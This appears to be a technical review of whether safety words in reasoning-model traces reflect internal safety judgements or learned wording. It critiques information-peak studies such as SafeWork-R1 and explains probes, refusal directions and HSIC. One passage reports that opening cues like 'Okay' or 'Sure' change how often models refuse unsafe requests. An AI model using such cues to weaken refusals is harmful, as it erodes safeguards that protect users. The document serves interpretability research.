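# Do safety-related and self-reflective words in reasoning models reflect internal safety representations or learned wording?

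## Reasoning models, safety words and the competing explanations

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a reasoning trace before giving its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The method brought large gains in mathematics and programming, and many researchers expected it to improve safety too, since a model that reasons first has a chance to notice that a request is dangerous. The trace does often contain words of caution when a request is risky. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, disagree about what those words reveal about the computation behind them. *SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) reports that a measure of information in its model's internal states surges at words such as "remember" and "avoid", and takes this as a sign that the model encodes safety internally.

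In this invented example, a user who has lost a key asks how to open the padlock on a shed, and the model writes the trace below. Italics mark thinking tokens (words of reflection or transition), and bold marks safety words (words tied to caution or rules).

> Okay, the user wants to open a padlock on a shed. *Hmm*, is that **legal**? It is if the shed is theirs. *Wait*, they never said whose shed it is. *So* I will suggest bolt cutters or a locksmith and **avoid** explaining how to pick the lock without leaving marks. **Remember** to mention proof of ownership.

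The final answer recommends a locksmith, mentions bolt cutters and leaves out lock picking. The word "avoid" may not mark the point at which the model's answer became fixed, though a reader would naturally assume that it does.

### How a trace comes about

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) denotes the prompt as a sequence x₁, …, x_P, the reasoning trace as r₁, …, r_τ and the final response as a. Special control tokens mark where the trace begins and ends, but the same network writes the trace and the response in the same way. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Once the model has written "avoid", that word is part of the input for every token that follows.

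For each token position, and at each of its layers, the network computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the hidden state of a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) as a running sum:

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer. The attention term adds information from other positions in the text, h′_ℓ is the sum after that step, and the MLP term, a small feed-forward network, transforms it further. The sum starts from h₀, a vector that stands for the token itself, so the hidden state at "avoid" contains that word's identity before the network has computed anything about burglars.

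At the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The model then draws the next token according to these probabilities. For example, if only three words could follow "a locksmith and", with scores of 4 for "avoid", 3 for "mention" and 2 for "describe", their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

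Two hidden states therefore contain information about the word "avoid". The model uses the hidden state at the preceding word, "and", to produce "avoid". The hidden state at "avoid" starts from the word itself, and the model uses it to produce the next word, "explaining". A study has to state which of the two it measures, but both contain the word's identity, so finding information about a safety word in the hidden states around it is unsurprising.

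Researchers also apply W_U to hidden states from earlier layers to see which word the model would write if the computation stopped there, a method called the logit lens or output-head decoding. Barez and colleagues warn that the resulting words show at most what information can be recovered from the hidden state, and the model may not use that information. Hidden states also hold much more than the prediction of the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences and the truth of statements from them. A hidden state could therefore also hold a judgement about harm, but this work doesn't show that it does.

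### The measuring tools

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and "avoid" appears in 80% of the traces on harmful requests and 20% of the traces on harmless ones. Checking a trace for the word reduces uncertainty about whether the request is harmful from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Knowing whether the request is harmful reduces uncertainty about whether the word appears by the same amount, and the measure does not show why the two are related. Barez and colleagues therefore treat such measures as useful for quantifying what a network encodes, but not as direct evidence of mechanism.

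A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, w·h + b, and predicts a property, such as eventual refusal, when the sum is large. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones, often by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). They can also retrain the probe on random labels to check how flexible it is. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. A probe that predicts refusal has not necessarily found a judgement of harm, because models also refuse harmless requests.

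Researchers compute a refusal direction by taking the mean hidden state over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the mean over matched prompts that it answers. The dot product of this direction with a new hidden state measures how strongly that state points towards refusal. Researchers can also add the direction to a hidden state, or remove it, and observe what the model does. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works in this way may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

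A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a hidden state h into many components, called SAE features, only a few of which are active at a time. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where D is a learned dictionary of directions and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Researchers name a feature, by hand or with a language model, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is therefore a hypothesis, and a feature labeled "caution" may respond to caution itself or to the word "avoid".

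### Four explanations of the same signal

Suppose one of these tools shows a strong signal at "avoid" in the padlock trace. The most ambitious reading, (a), is that the hidden state there encodes a judgement about harm, namely that instructions for picking a lock without leaving a mark would suit a burglar, and that this judgement causes the model to leave lock picking out of its answer. The Shanghai laboratory leans towards this reading of its own result.

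A more deflationary explanation, (b), is that the hidden state encodes only the word about to be written. Training texts pair risky topics with cautious phrases, and the model has learned to produce those phrases, much as people close letters with "kind regards" whatever they feel. Research on other cue words shows how strongly training text can influence a model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers opened responses with cues such as "Okay", "Sure" or "I'm sorry" and searched a set of training documents for the most similar hidden states. Directly after an "Okay" that followed a paragraph break, all the nearest neighbours came from reasoning traces, but later in the response only 0.11 to 0.16 of them did. "Okay" after a space produced different hidden states. The cues also affected how often models refused unsafe requests, and the effect of "Okay"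 varied between model families. Learned wording can apparently affect safety with no judgement behind it, so safety words could still matter if explanation (b) is correct.

Judgement and wording may also both be present and coupled, which is explanation (c). Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this point about reasoning and its typical vocabulary in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, where they regard the two as often coupled rather than opposed. In the padlock trace, a judgement might raise the score of "avoid", and the written word, now part of the input, might make more caution likely, including the sentence that begins with "Remember". This is perhaps the most natural explanation, but also the hardest to test, because the judgement and the word rise and fall together in ordinary traces. Passive measurement can't separate them, so an experimenter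 has to construct cases in which one occurs without the other.

Explanation (d) is that a safety judgement exists but is located elsewhere, for instance before the trace begins. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that does not reason has to settle whether to refuse before its first word. A reasoning model might do something similar. Ri and colleagues could predict the final refusal or compliance from the hidden state at the first token of the trace, while the text of that token was of little or no help. In the padlock case, the outcome might already be settled by the time the model writes "Okay". *First Token Matters* (2026) found that affirmative openings dominated the last layers of the network whether the model went on to refuse or to produce harmful instructions, so the "Okay" would not reveal the outcome.

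However, another result from Yamaguchi and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a decision made entirely early on. The outcome varied much less when they held a trace fixed than when the model could write a new one, so the trace has some influence on the answer. Explanations (b) and (d) could also both be true, since a model could reach its verdict at the end of the prompt and then write "avoid" because it learned that wording. Each explanation concerns a signal at a given place in the text, and a finding about one place does not apply to another.

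### What genuine encoding would require

The phrase "internally encoding safety" is vague enough to fit all of these explanations. It becomes testable if the signal has to meet four conditions.

1. It appears in safety cases and not otherwise. It should be strong for the padlock request and weak for a request for a pancake recipe.
2. It does not appear when the same words occur without the matter. "Avoid overmixing, and remember to rest the batter" contains two safety words and no danger.
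3. It survives paraphrase. "Better leave out how to pick it" should produce the signal just as "avoid explaining how to pick it" does.
4. Changing it changes what the model does. With the signal suppressed, the model should explain lock picking more often.

The first three adapt Ma and colleagues' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The fourth has a precedent in philosophy. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposed criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property. One criterion is that the model uses the pattern's information about the property to perform its task.

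A probe can classify examples accurately without detecting the property it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning without error at layer 32, but differences in task format accounted for all of that accuracy. The same problem can arise with safety data. If the harmful prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long, polite questions, a probe can score very well by detecting length or politeness.

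Barez and colleagues score an effect's consistency across paraphrases as 1 − Var(s) / mean(s²), where s is the effect of an intervention on the signal, measured separately for each rewording of a text. If suppressing the signal lowers the refusal rate by 0.3 in each of three rewordings, the consistency is 1. If it lowers the rate by 0.6 in the version with "avoid" and has no effect in the other two, the average effect is still 0.2, but the consistency falls to one third and explanation (b) becomes more plausible.

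For the fourth demand, their survey offers a necessity score, the share of a behaviour that disappears when one removes the component being tested. If the model withholds lock-picking instructions in 80 of 100 runs, and in 20 of 100 after the removal, the score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. This number is meaningful only in comparison with the effect of removing random components of the same size. It is also important not to edit the text of the trace. Deleting the written word "avoid" could change the answer under any of the explanations, because later tokens depend on that text, so the change would be weak evidence of a judgement.

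Some philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes this condition alongside information and use, whereas *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a list of diagnostic criteria can omit it. The condition suggests a good test even if it is not a requirement. If the model mistakes the owner of the shed for a burglar, a signal that encodes the model's judgement should be strong even though the request is harmless.

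### Decodable by an observer, used by the model

The fourth demand is the hardest to meet, and researchers long overlooked it. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds in it.

A toy network shows how harmfulness can be decodable from part of a hidden state that has no effect on the word the network writes. Its last hidden state has two numbers, and both are +1 when the request is harmful and −1 when it is harmless. The score for writing "avoid" is equal to the second number, the score for writing "explain" is always 0, and the network writes whichever word scores higher. A probe trained on the first number will identify harmful requests without error, but changing that number doesn't change what the network writes. Changing the second number from +1 to −1 on a harmful request lowers the score for "avoid"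 from 1 to −1, so the network writes "explain" instead.

If the toy network instead scored "avoid" as the sum of both numbers, "avoid" would win by 2 to 0 on a harmful request. With the first number set to 0, it would still win by 1 to 0, even though the network uses that number. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that information is unused, because there may be a second copy. In real models, a hidden state that has no effect on the next word can also affect later words through attention, so an experimenter has to track the effect through to the final answer.

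*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same gap outside toy models, in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but swapping those states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a hidden state is irrelevant to the answer.

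*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on the first step of a small model's reasoning predicted whether the reasoning would succeed almost as well as a probe on the full trace (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.800), though the sample had only 89 cases. The model still went on to write further incorrect steps, and the paper describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal. An early signal of danger could likewise predict refusal without causing it, so early prediction of refusal cannot by itself establish explanation (d).

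A probe can also rely on a mix of features that the model uses and features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split hidden states into features and compared those a probe relied on with those the model relied on. Removing the features they shared flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number of random features. Many of the features with weight in the probe carried information that the model did not rely on, and the probe's weights alone did not show which ones these were.

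## How information peaks are measured: the work on mathematical reasoning

Before *SafeWork-R1* reported surges at safety words, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar peaks in mathematical reasoning. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, they ran reasoning models on competition problems and scored each hidden state by how strongly it depended on the correct solution. Most scores were low and steady, but a few were much higher, many of them where the model was about to write "So", "Hmm" or "Wait". The team, which included researchers from the laboratory that developed SafeWork-R1, concluded that the hidden states at these thinking tokens are unusually informative about the answer.

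### From hidden states to peaks

The method uses a problem x and a reference solution y. As the model writes its trace for x, at each step t the researchers record h_t, the last-layer hidden state from which the model produces token t. (In the padlock trace, the state for "avoid" would be the one at the preceding word, "and".) They then feed the model the reference solution alone and record one hidden state for it, h_y. In the version Qian and colleagues published at NeurIPS, y includes the solution's intermediate steps, so h_y represents several lines of reasoning as well as the final number.

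Mutual information is difficult to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. The researchers therefore use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures whether cases that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. For n pairs of values (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n), they give the formula as

HSIC(X,Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_X is an n × n table of similarities between the x values, and K_Y is the same for the y values. Each entry comes from a Gaussian kernel,

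k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls, and Qian and colleagues chose it by a search over the range from 50 to 400. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the row and column averages from each table. The trace, tr, then multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products.

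Suppose the x values are the heights of four people, two short and two tall, and the y values are their shoe sizes. We use a simple kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. After H removes the averages, every entry in both tables is +½ or −½. If the two tall people have the large feet, the tables match, all 16 products are +¼, and HSIC is 4/9, or 0.44. If one tall person and one short person have the large feet, half of the products are −¼ and HSIC is 0.

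Repeating the calculation for every step gives a sequence of scores m₁, …, m_T. Step t is an information peak if

m_t > Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the scores lie. Take the short trace "Ten percent is 8. So 15% is 12", with the full stop counted as a step, and suppose the nine scores are 0.12, 0.14, 0.11, 0.13, 0.12, 0.30, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.14. Then Q₁ is 0.12, Q₃ is 0.14 and the threshold is 0.14 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.17. Only the score of 0.30, at "So", is a peak. In a more variable trace with quartiles of 0.08 and 0.18, the threshold would be 0.33 and the same score would not count.

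Finally, the researchers use output-head decoding to turn each peak into a word, namely the token that gets the highest probability from h_t.

### What Qian and colleagues found

The researchers ran six reasoning models on 100 problems drawn at random from the training split of MATH, a collection of competition problems with step-by-step solutions. Five of the models belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models further in reasoning. The sixth is QwQ-32B, from the Qwen team. The researchers also measured the model that each DeepSeek model started from. The table below calls these starting models "base", although the 70B one had already been tuned to follow instructions. Peak height is the average distance of the peaks above the median score, in units of Q₃ − Q₁.

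| Reasoning model | Peaks per trace | Steps per trace | Share of steps | Mean score, base → reasoning | Peak height, base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 2.57 | 507.97 | 0.51% | 2.20 → 3.30 | 2.63 → 2.75 |
| Llama-8B | 24.54 | 511.03 | 4.80% | 0.086 → 0.128 | 3.36 → 4.52 |
| Qwen-14B | 18.30 | 510.09 | 3.59% | 1.31 → 3.35 | 2.65 → 3.08 |
| Qwen-32B | 10.82 | 511.22 | 2.12% | 1.77 → 4.04 | 2.55 → 2.60 |
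| QwQ-32B | 5.41 | 489.80 | 1.10% | – | – |
| Llama-70B | 16.60 | 512.00 | 3.24% | 0.040 → 0.060 | 2.43 → 3.29 |

The mean score, the standard deviation of the scores and the peak height are higher after reasoning training in all five pairs. Two of the increases in peak height are very small, and the researchers give no error margins for them. Qian and colleagues later repeated the comparison for Llama-8B and Qwen-14B on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MedQA, which has medical exam questions. Peak height rose again in all four cases, such as from 3.52 to 4.08 for Llama-8B on GPQA and from 2.44 to 2.63 for Qwen-14B on MedQA. The scores do seem to change with reasoning training, though the base models have peaks too.

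The words at the peaks vary between models. "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay" are frequent in four of the DeepSeek models. The exception, Qwen-7B, started from a model specialised in mathematics and has more peaks at "To", "and" and "Since". In QwQ-32B, the frequent words are "To", "the", "we" and "Let", few of which express reflection. The researchers removed punctuation and other tokens with little meaning and kept fifteen thinking tokens, including "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "But", "Therefore" and "Maybe".

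### One trace, one answer, and the missing sample

The HSIC formula uses n pairs of values, but Qian and colleagues describe only one pair per step, h_t and h_y, and do not state what the n pairs are. With n = 1, the matrix H is zero and the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

Perhaps each of the 100 problems supplies a pair at a given step. HSIC would then measure dependence across problems, which is the closest match to mutual information. But this would produce one curve for the whole set, whereas the researchers show a separate curve for each problem.

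The pairs could also be the entries of the two vectors, so that pair i consists of the i-th entry of h_t and the i-th entry of h_y. A partial replication by Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, offers some indirect support for this. They write that they follow the implementation of Qian and colleagues and use 512 entries sampled from the last-layer hidden state, which would be a natural way to limit n. They do not explain the role of these entries either, so the question remains open.

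It matters a great deal for the interpretation. If entries are the samples, and most of them differ by much less than σ, the printed formula reduces to approximately

HSIC ≈ Cov(h_t, h_y)² / σ⁴

where the covariance runs over the entries of the two vectors. A high score would mean that h_t and h_y have similar patterns of high and low entries, or that their entries are large. This is a measure of resemblance between two vectors. They might resemble each other because h_t contains the answer, but also because both come from mathematical prose or both precede the start of a new sentence.

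Mutual information, by contrast, is only defined for quantities that vary. For one problem and a model that always picks its most probable token, h_t and h_y are fixed vectors, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. A claim that a hidden state is informative about the answer must therefore refer to many problems with different answers, and a score computed from a single trace is at best a proxy for the mutual information across those problems.

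Qian and colleagues do not report a simple control, which would be to score each trace against the solution to a different problem. If the peaks stayed in place, they would have little to do with the right answer.

With a Gaussian kernel, the printed formula can't give a score above 1, because the entries of each similarity table lie between 0 and 1. But the mean scores in the table above reach 4.04, and Yauw and colleagues also report average peak scores of around 3 for some groups of problems, so the results can't have come from exactly this formula. The researchers may have used a normalised variant of HSIC, which can exceed 1, but the paper doesn't mention this.

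### Scale and bandwidth

Even with a well-defined sample, HSIC is only a proxy for mutual information. With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, both measures are zero exactly when two variables are independent, but they can behave differently when the variables are dependent. Multiplying a variable by a nonzero constant leaves mutual information unchanged, since 2X carries the same information as X, but it changes HSIC if the kernel bandwidth σ is fixed. For example, two hidden states at a distance of σ have a kernel value of e^(−1/2), or 0.61, and doubling both vectors lowers it to e^(−2), or 0.14. *Towards Robust Scale-Invariant Mutual Information Estimators* describes the same sensitivity to scale in many estimators of mutual information itself.

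This weakens the comparison with base models. Reasoning training could change the typical size of a model's hidden states, which would shift the mean score even if the information stayed the same. Each model also writes its own trace, so the models are compared on different text. Peak height is safer than the mean because it is relative to the spread of scores in the same trace. A change of scale can still affect it, though, because the kernel is not linear.

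Yauw and colleagues tested how much the choice of bandwidth matters by computing peaks for the DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B at five bandwidths, on 200 problems in each of four domains. On grade-school mathematics, the share of problems with at least one peak rose from 52% at σ = 10 to 62.5% at σ = 50 and 94% at σ = 200. On logic problems, it fell from 41.5% to zero, then rose to 60.5%. The same hidden states can therefore have many peaks or none depending on the bandwidth, which is not a property of the model.

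The words at the peaks also changed with bandwidth. Yauw and colleagues summarise the pattern as punctuation and spaces at narrow bandwidths and reasoning words such as "So" and "Let" at wide ones. Their detailed results fit this summary for logic and commonsense questions, but not for mathematics, where the three most common peak tokens were punctuation, spaces or digits at every bandwidth. Two of those bandwidths, σ = 100 and σ = 200, are within the range that Qian and colleagues searched. The two studies used different mathematics problems, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But Qian and colleagues do not explain how they chose among bandwidths, so it is unclear whether other choices would have produced a different list of words.

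### How unusual are the peaks?

The rule for peaks will find some in almost any long sequence of numbers. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would lie 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and 0.35% of steps would exceed it. That amounts to 1.8 steps in a trace of 512, and Qwen-7B averaged 2.57. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, 1/(4 × 3^1.5), or 4.8%, of steps would exceed the threshold. Llama-8B has the highest rate of the six models, also 4.8%. The models' peak rates therefore cover about the same range as these two distributions, neither of which has a distinct group of peaks.

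Peak height is more informative. It would average about 2.2 under the normal distribution and 3.0 under the exponential one. Llama-8B's peak height of 4.52 is well above both, so its highest scores stand apart from the rest. The peak heights for Qwen-7B (2.75) and Qwen-32B (2.60) fall between the two averages and are unremarkable.

The rule for identifying peaks ignores the order of the steps, although Qian and colleagues describe peaks as sudden increases. The same scores would count as peaks if the steps of a trace were shuffled, and a score that climbed slowly over fifty steps could end in a run of peaks. Qian and colleagues also take the irregular intervals between peaks as a hint that peaks arise at key moments, but randomly scattered points are irregularly spaced too.

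The trace lengths almost certainly reflect a limit of 512 tokens, though the paper doesn't mention one. Reasoning traces normally vary widely in length, but five of the six models average between 508 and 512 steps, and Llama-70B averages exactly 512.00. Traces on competition problems are often much longer. In the researchers' own experiments with longer answers, Llama-8B's accuracy levelled off only at a limit of about 1,024 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and around 3,000 on the harder AIME24 competition problems. The measurements therefore probably cover the opening of most traces, where the model restates the problem and plans, and miss many later passages where it checks its work or settles on an answer.

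In the study by Yauw and colleagues, Qwen-14B began all 200 of its mathematics traces with "Okay", and Qwen-7B began 192 of 200 with "First". The first position was a peak in 27% to 58% of traces, depending on the model, and the opening word was the peak token that recurred most reliably when the models solved the same problems again. A word that opens every trace cannot distinguish one answer from another. The hidden state behind it might, but a high score at that position more likely reflects something all the traces share.

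### The words at the peaks

Decoding a last-layer hidden state with the output head repeats the calculation that the model uses to choose its next token. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model always writes its most probable token, and decoding h_t returns the word it wrote at step t. The result can differ if one skips the normalisation that models apply before the output matrix, but the difference would not reveal anything about the model's reasoning. The list of peak words is therefore a list of what the model wrote at high-scoring steps, which anyone could compile from the text without decoding. It adds no evidence that the hidden state at a peak contained the idea of pausing to reflect.

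This makes the method a poor test between explanation (a), that the hidden state encodes a judgement, and explanation (b), that it encodes only the word about to appear. Under both explanations, a last-layer state that is about to produce "Wait" has to encode "Wait". Decoding at earlier layers would be somewhat less circular, because the next word is not yet settled there.

The counts also lack a baseline. "So" is common in reasoning traces, and Qian and colleagues do not compare its frequency at peaks with its frequency elsewhere. If "So" made up 3% of all tokens and 3% of peak tokens, its presence at peaks would not show a link between the word and the peaks.

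These words may turn up because of their position in the sentence rather than their meaning. All fifteen on the researchers' list begin with a capital letter, so they mostly open sentences. The researchers do not specify which token of the reference solution supplies h_y. If it is the last one, h_y is the state from which the model would continue after a finished text, and states at the end of any sentence might resemble it. The model would then produce sentence openers from such states, whether reflective or not. "The", one of the frequent peak words, opens many sentences without expressing reflection. On MedQA, Qian and colleagues found peaks at "She", "He", "Perform" and "Admin", the last of which is probably the start of "Administer". These look more like typical openings in medical text than like moments of deliberation. The lowercase "and" and "the" don't fit this account, and nobody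 has tested it directly, but it would be easy to compare peak words with other sentence openers.

Qian and colleagues also show that accuracy falls when they prevent models from writing thinking tokens, but this tests the words and not the scores. The same is true of their method for improving accuracy, representation recycling. Whenever the model writes a thinking token, they pass the hidden state at one of the middle or upper layers through that layer a second time:

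h′ = TF(h)

where TF is the layer's computation and h is the output it has already produced. This improved the accuracy of Llama-8B on AIME24 by 20% of its original value. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain is five problems at the very most. Since the correct solution isn't available while a model is working, the trigger is the word itself, with no HSIC calculation. The researchers do not report what happens if one recycles states at ordinary words, which might help just as much.

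### Do peaks recur, and do they matter for correctness?

Yauw and colleagues had three of the DeepSeek models solve 200 grade-school problems three times each, with some randomness in the choice of words. For each problem with peaks, they divided the number of peaks common to all three runs by the number that occurred in any of them. This ratio averaged 0.28 for Qwen-14B, 0.23 for Qwen-7B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. Some of this instability is expected because the text differs from run to run. Yauw and colleagues conclude that peaks from a single run support claims about the overall distribution of peaks, but not about particular tokens.

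Qwen-14B had no peaks in any of its three runs on 53% of the problems. It was still the most accurate of the three models, solving 188 of the 200 problems in every run, and 99 of those 188 had no peak in any run. Llama-8B had peaks on 98% of the problems but solved only 58% of them consistently. The comparison between models is loose because Yauw and colleagues used a different bandwidth for Llama-8B, and a different bandwidth might also have revealed peaks in the 99 problems. But if peaks as measured here mark crucial steps of reasoning, Qwen-14B often solved problems without them.

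Within each model, the recurrence of peaks did not differ significantly between problems the model always solved and the rest (p-values from 0.07 to 0.31). Yauw and colleagues do report a strong link between peaks and reasoning quality, with fewer and weaker peaks in "genuine" solutions than in "lucky" ones. The reported direction appears to be reversed, because a problem counts as genuine only if at least one peak recurs in all three runs, while 99 of the 120 lucky problems for Qwen-14B had no peaks. The genuine group must therefore have more peaks in that model, and the difference largely follows from how they formed the groups.

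However, the peaks are probably not pure noise. Yauw and colleagues decoded a next-word prediction from the hidden states at every layer and recorded the layer from which it stayed close to the final prediction. Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens settled only in about the last 15% of layers, compared with 46% to 76% of all tokens. Predictions for these words therefore seem to settle later than for most others. That would fit real deliberation, but also the start of a sentence, where many different words could follow.

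### The two theorems

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems that relate information about the answer to the chance of a wrong answer. Let p_e be the probability that the model's answer ŷ differs from the correct answer y, let H(y) be the uncertainty about y before the trace begins, and let |𝒴| be the number of possible answers. The first theorem gives a minimum for the error:

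p_e ≥ [H(y) − Σ_j I(y; h_j | h_<j) − H_b(p_e)] / log(|𝒴| − 1)

The second gives a maximum:

p_e ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σ_j I(y; h_j | h_<j)]

The term I(y; h_j | h_<j) is the information about the answer that step j adds to what the earlier steps contain, and H_b(p_e) is the uncertainty about whether the model is right. By the chain rule of information, the sum of the first term over all steps equals I(y; h₁, …, h_T), the information about the answer that all the hidden states contain together. Both theorems therefore depend on how much uncertainty about the answer remains given all the hidden states.

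For example, a question with 16 equally likely answers has an initial uncertainty of 4 bits. If the hidden states jointly provide 3 bits, 1 bit remains, and the theorems place the error between about 12% and 50%. If they provide all 4 bits, both limits fall to zero.

The first theorem is a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and it is sound. A model can't reliably give an answer if its hidden states contain no information about it. But neither theorem uses the HSIC score of a single step. That score compares h_t alone with the solution, whereas the theorems use a sum of the new information each step adds to the earlier ones. Suppose a model works out the answer at step 200 and repeats it at step 220. Both states could have high scores, but the second would add nothing to the sum. A trace with many peaks may therefore contain no more information than a trace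 with one.

The second theorem has a more serious problem, because it is false as a statement about the model's own answers. The proof replaces the model's error with 1 − max_i Pr(y = i | h₁, …, h_T), which is the error of an ideal reader who sees all the hidden states and always picks the most probable answer. The model may do much worse. For example, its hidden states could reveal perfectly whether a number is odd or even while it always writes the opposite. No uncertainty would remain, so the theorem would put the error at zero, but the model would be wrong every time. The proof treats information that an observer could decode as information that the model uses, much as early work on probes did.

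The theorems do little to explain peaks in the middle of a trace, even for the ideal reader. The text of a mathematics problem already determines its answer. If the first hidden state differs for every problem in the set, as expected for a vector with thousands of entries, then in principle it identifies both the problem and the answer. The first term of the sum then equals H(y), and every later term is zero. Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract the answer, which reasoning is supposed to supply.

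Qian and colleagues call their theorems preliminary insights. They argue only that, for traces of equal length, peaks may raise total information and so potentially lower the error. In the conference version, they add that total information cannot grow without limit as traces get longer, and that errors may build up along the way. They also list two limitations of the study as a whole. They analysed single tokens, though dividing traces into logical steps might show something different, and they left the mechanism that produces the peaks largely unexplored.

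## Information peaks at safety words

The Shanghai laboratory published *SafeWork-R1* in July 2025, a month after Qian and colleagues first released their study of mathematics. *SafeWork-R1* applied the same method to risky questions. A math competition problem comes with a correct solution, but a question about opening a padlock has many acceptable answers, so the researchers had to produce their own reference answers.

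### Peaks and word counts

The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o a varied set of safety-related questions. They classified each response with their safety verifier, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B they had trained on labelled responses, and kept those classified as safe. The labels include three kinds of safe response: a refusal, an answer with a warning, and an answer that involves no risk. A reference for the padlock question could therefore be a one-line refusal or a page of advice on locksmiths that ends with a warning.

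Next, *SafeWork-R1* measures the mutual information between the model's hidden state at each step and the reference. It cites Qian and colleagues for the method, so it presumably uses HSIC as a proxy and output-head decoding to find the words. At certain steps the score "surges dramatically", and the words most associated with these peaks include "Always", "Unauthorized", "Legal", "Safety" and "Remember". The distribution of peak words comes from the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, whereas the main model is based on one with 72 billion.

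The researchers also compared the peak words of Qwen2.5-VL-7B under different kinds of training. Their "safe and efficient" training rewards short responses as well as safe ones. For a general question, they sample several responses and give the shorter half a bonus and the longer half a penalty. At their weight of 0.05, if every response earned a reward of 1, each short one would gain 0.025 and each long one would lose 0.025. On safety questions, they omit this adjustment and use the reward from their verifiers.

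"Avoid", "Professional" and "Legal" were new among the peak words after this training, and "Remember" and "Always" became more frequent, presumably compared with the model before training. A second comparison isolates the effect of training for short responses. The model trained this way had fewer peaks at "However" and "But", and more at "Avoid" and "Remember", than a model trained without pressure to be brief.

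### From measurement to interpretation

The measurements are scores, the words at the highest scores, and how often those words appear in differently trained models. From the scores, the researchers conclude that hidden states move closer to a safe answer at particular moments, which they say "suggests the model is internally encoding safety-relevant signals". From the words, they infer that the model "spontaneously focuses on safety-oriented concepts at those moments" and so steers the later text towards safer tokens. The claim about steering is causal, and the measurements don't test it, because the researchers did not change a hidden state at a peak and observe what followed.

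They also describe hidden states at the peaks as more aligned with "the final safe output". However, GPT-4o wrote the reference, and SafeWork-R1 may write a quite different or even unsafe answer. A high score against the reference is therefore not evidence that the model is approaching its own final answer.

Qian and colleagues are most cautious about transition words. "However" and "But", they write, "may introduce the risks of steering the response away from caution", and the shift towards safety words "may potentially reinforce" safer phrasing. Even this hedged claim is doubtful, because "However" can turn a text towards caution as well as away from it. In the padlock trace, "However, they never said whose shed it is" would make the model more careful. Qian and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that models learn to use "however" and "sorry" during safety training to avoid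 harmful output.

### Missing numbers and controls

Qian and colleagues reported their sample size, 100 problems, and the share of steps that were peaks. The laboratory reports neither figure for safety. It also omits the height of the peaks and the kernel bandwidth, σ. The bandwidth may matter more here than in mathematics because the references are ordinary prose. Yauw and colleagues scored the DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B on commonsense questions, using written explanations as references. They found a peak in 46.5% of problems at σ = 10, 4% at σ = 50 and 88% at σ = 200.

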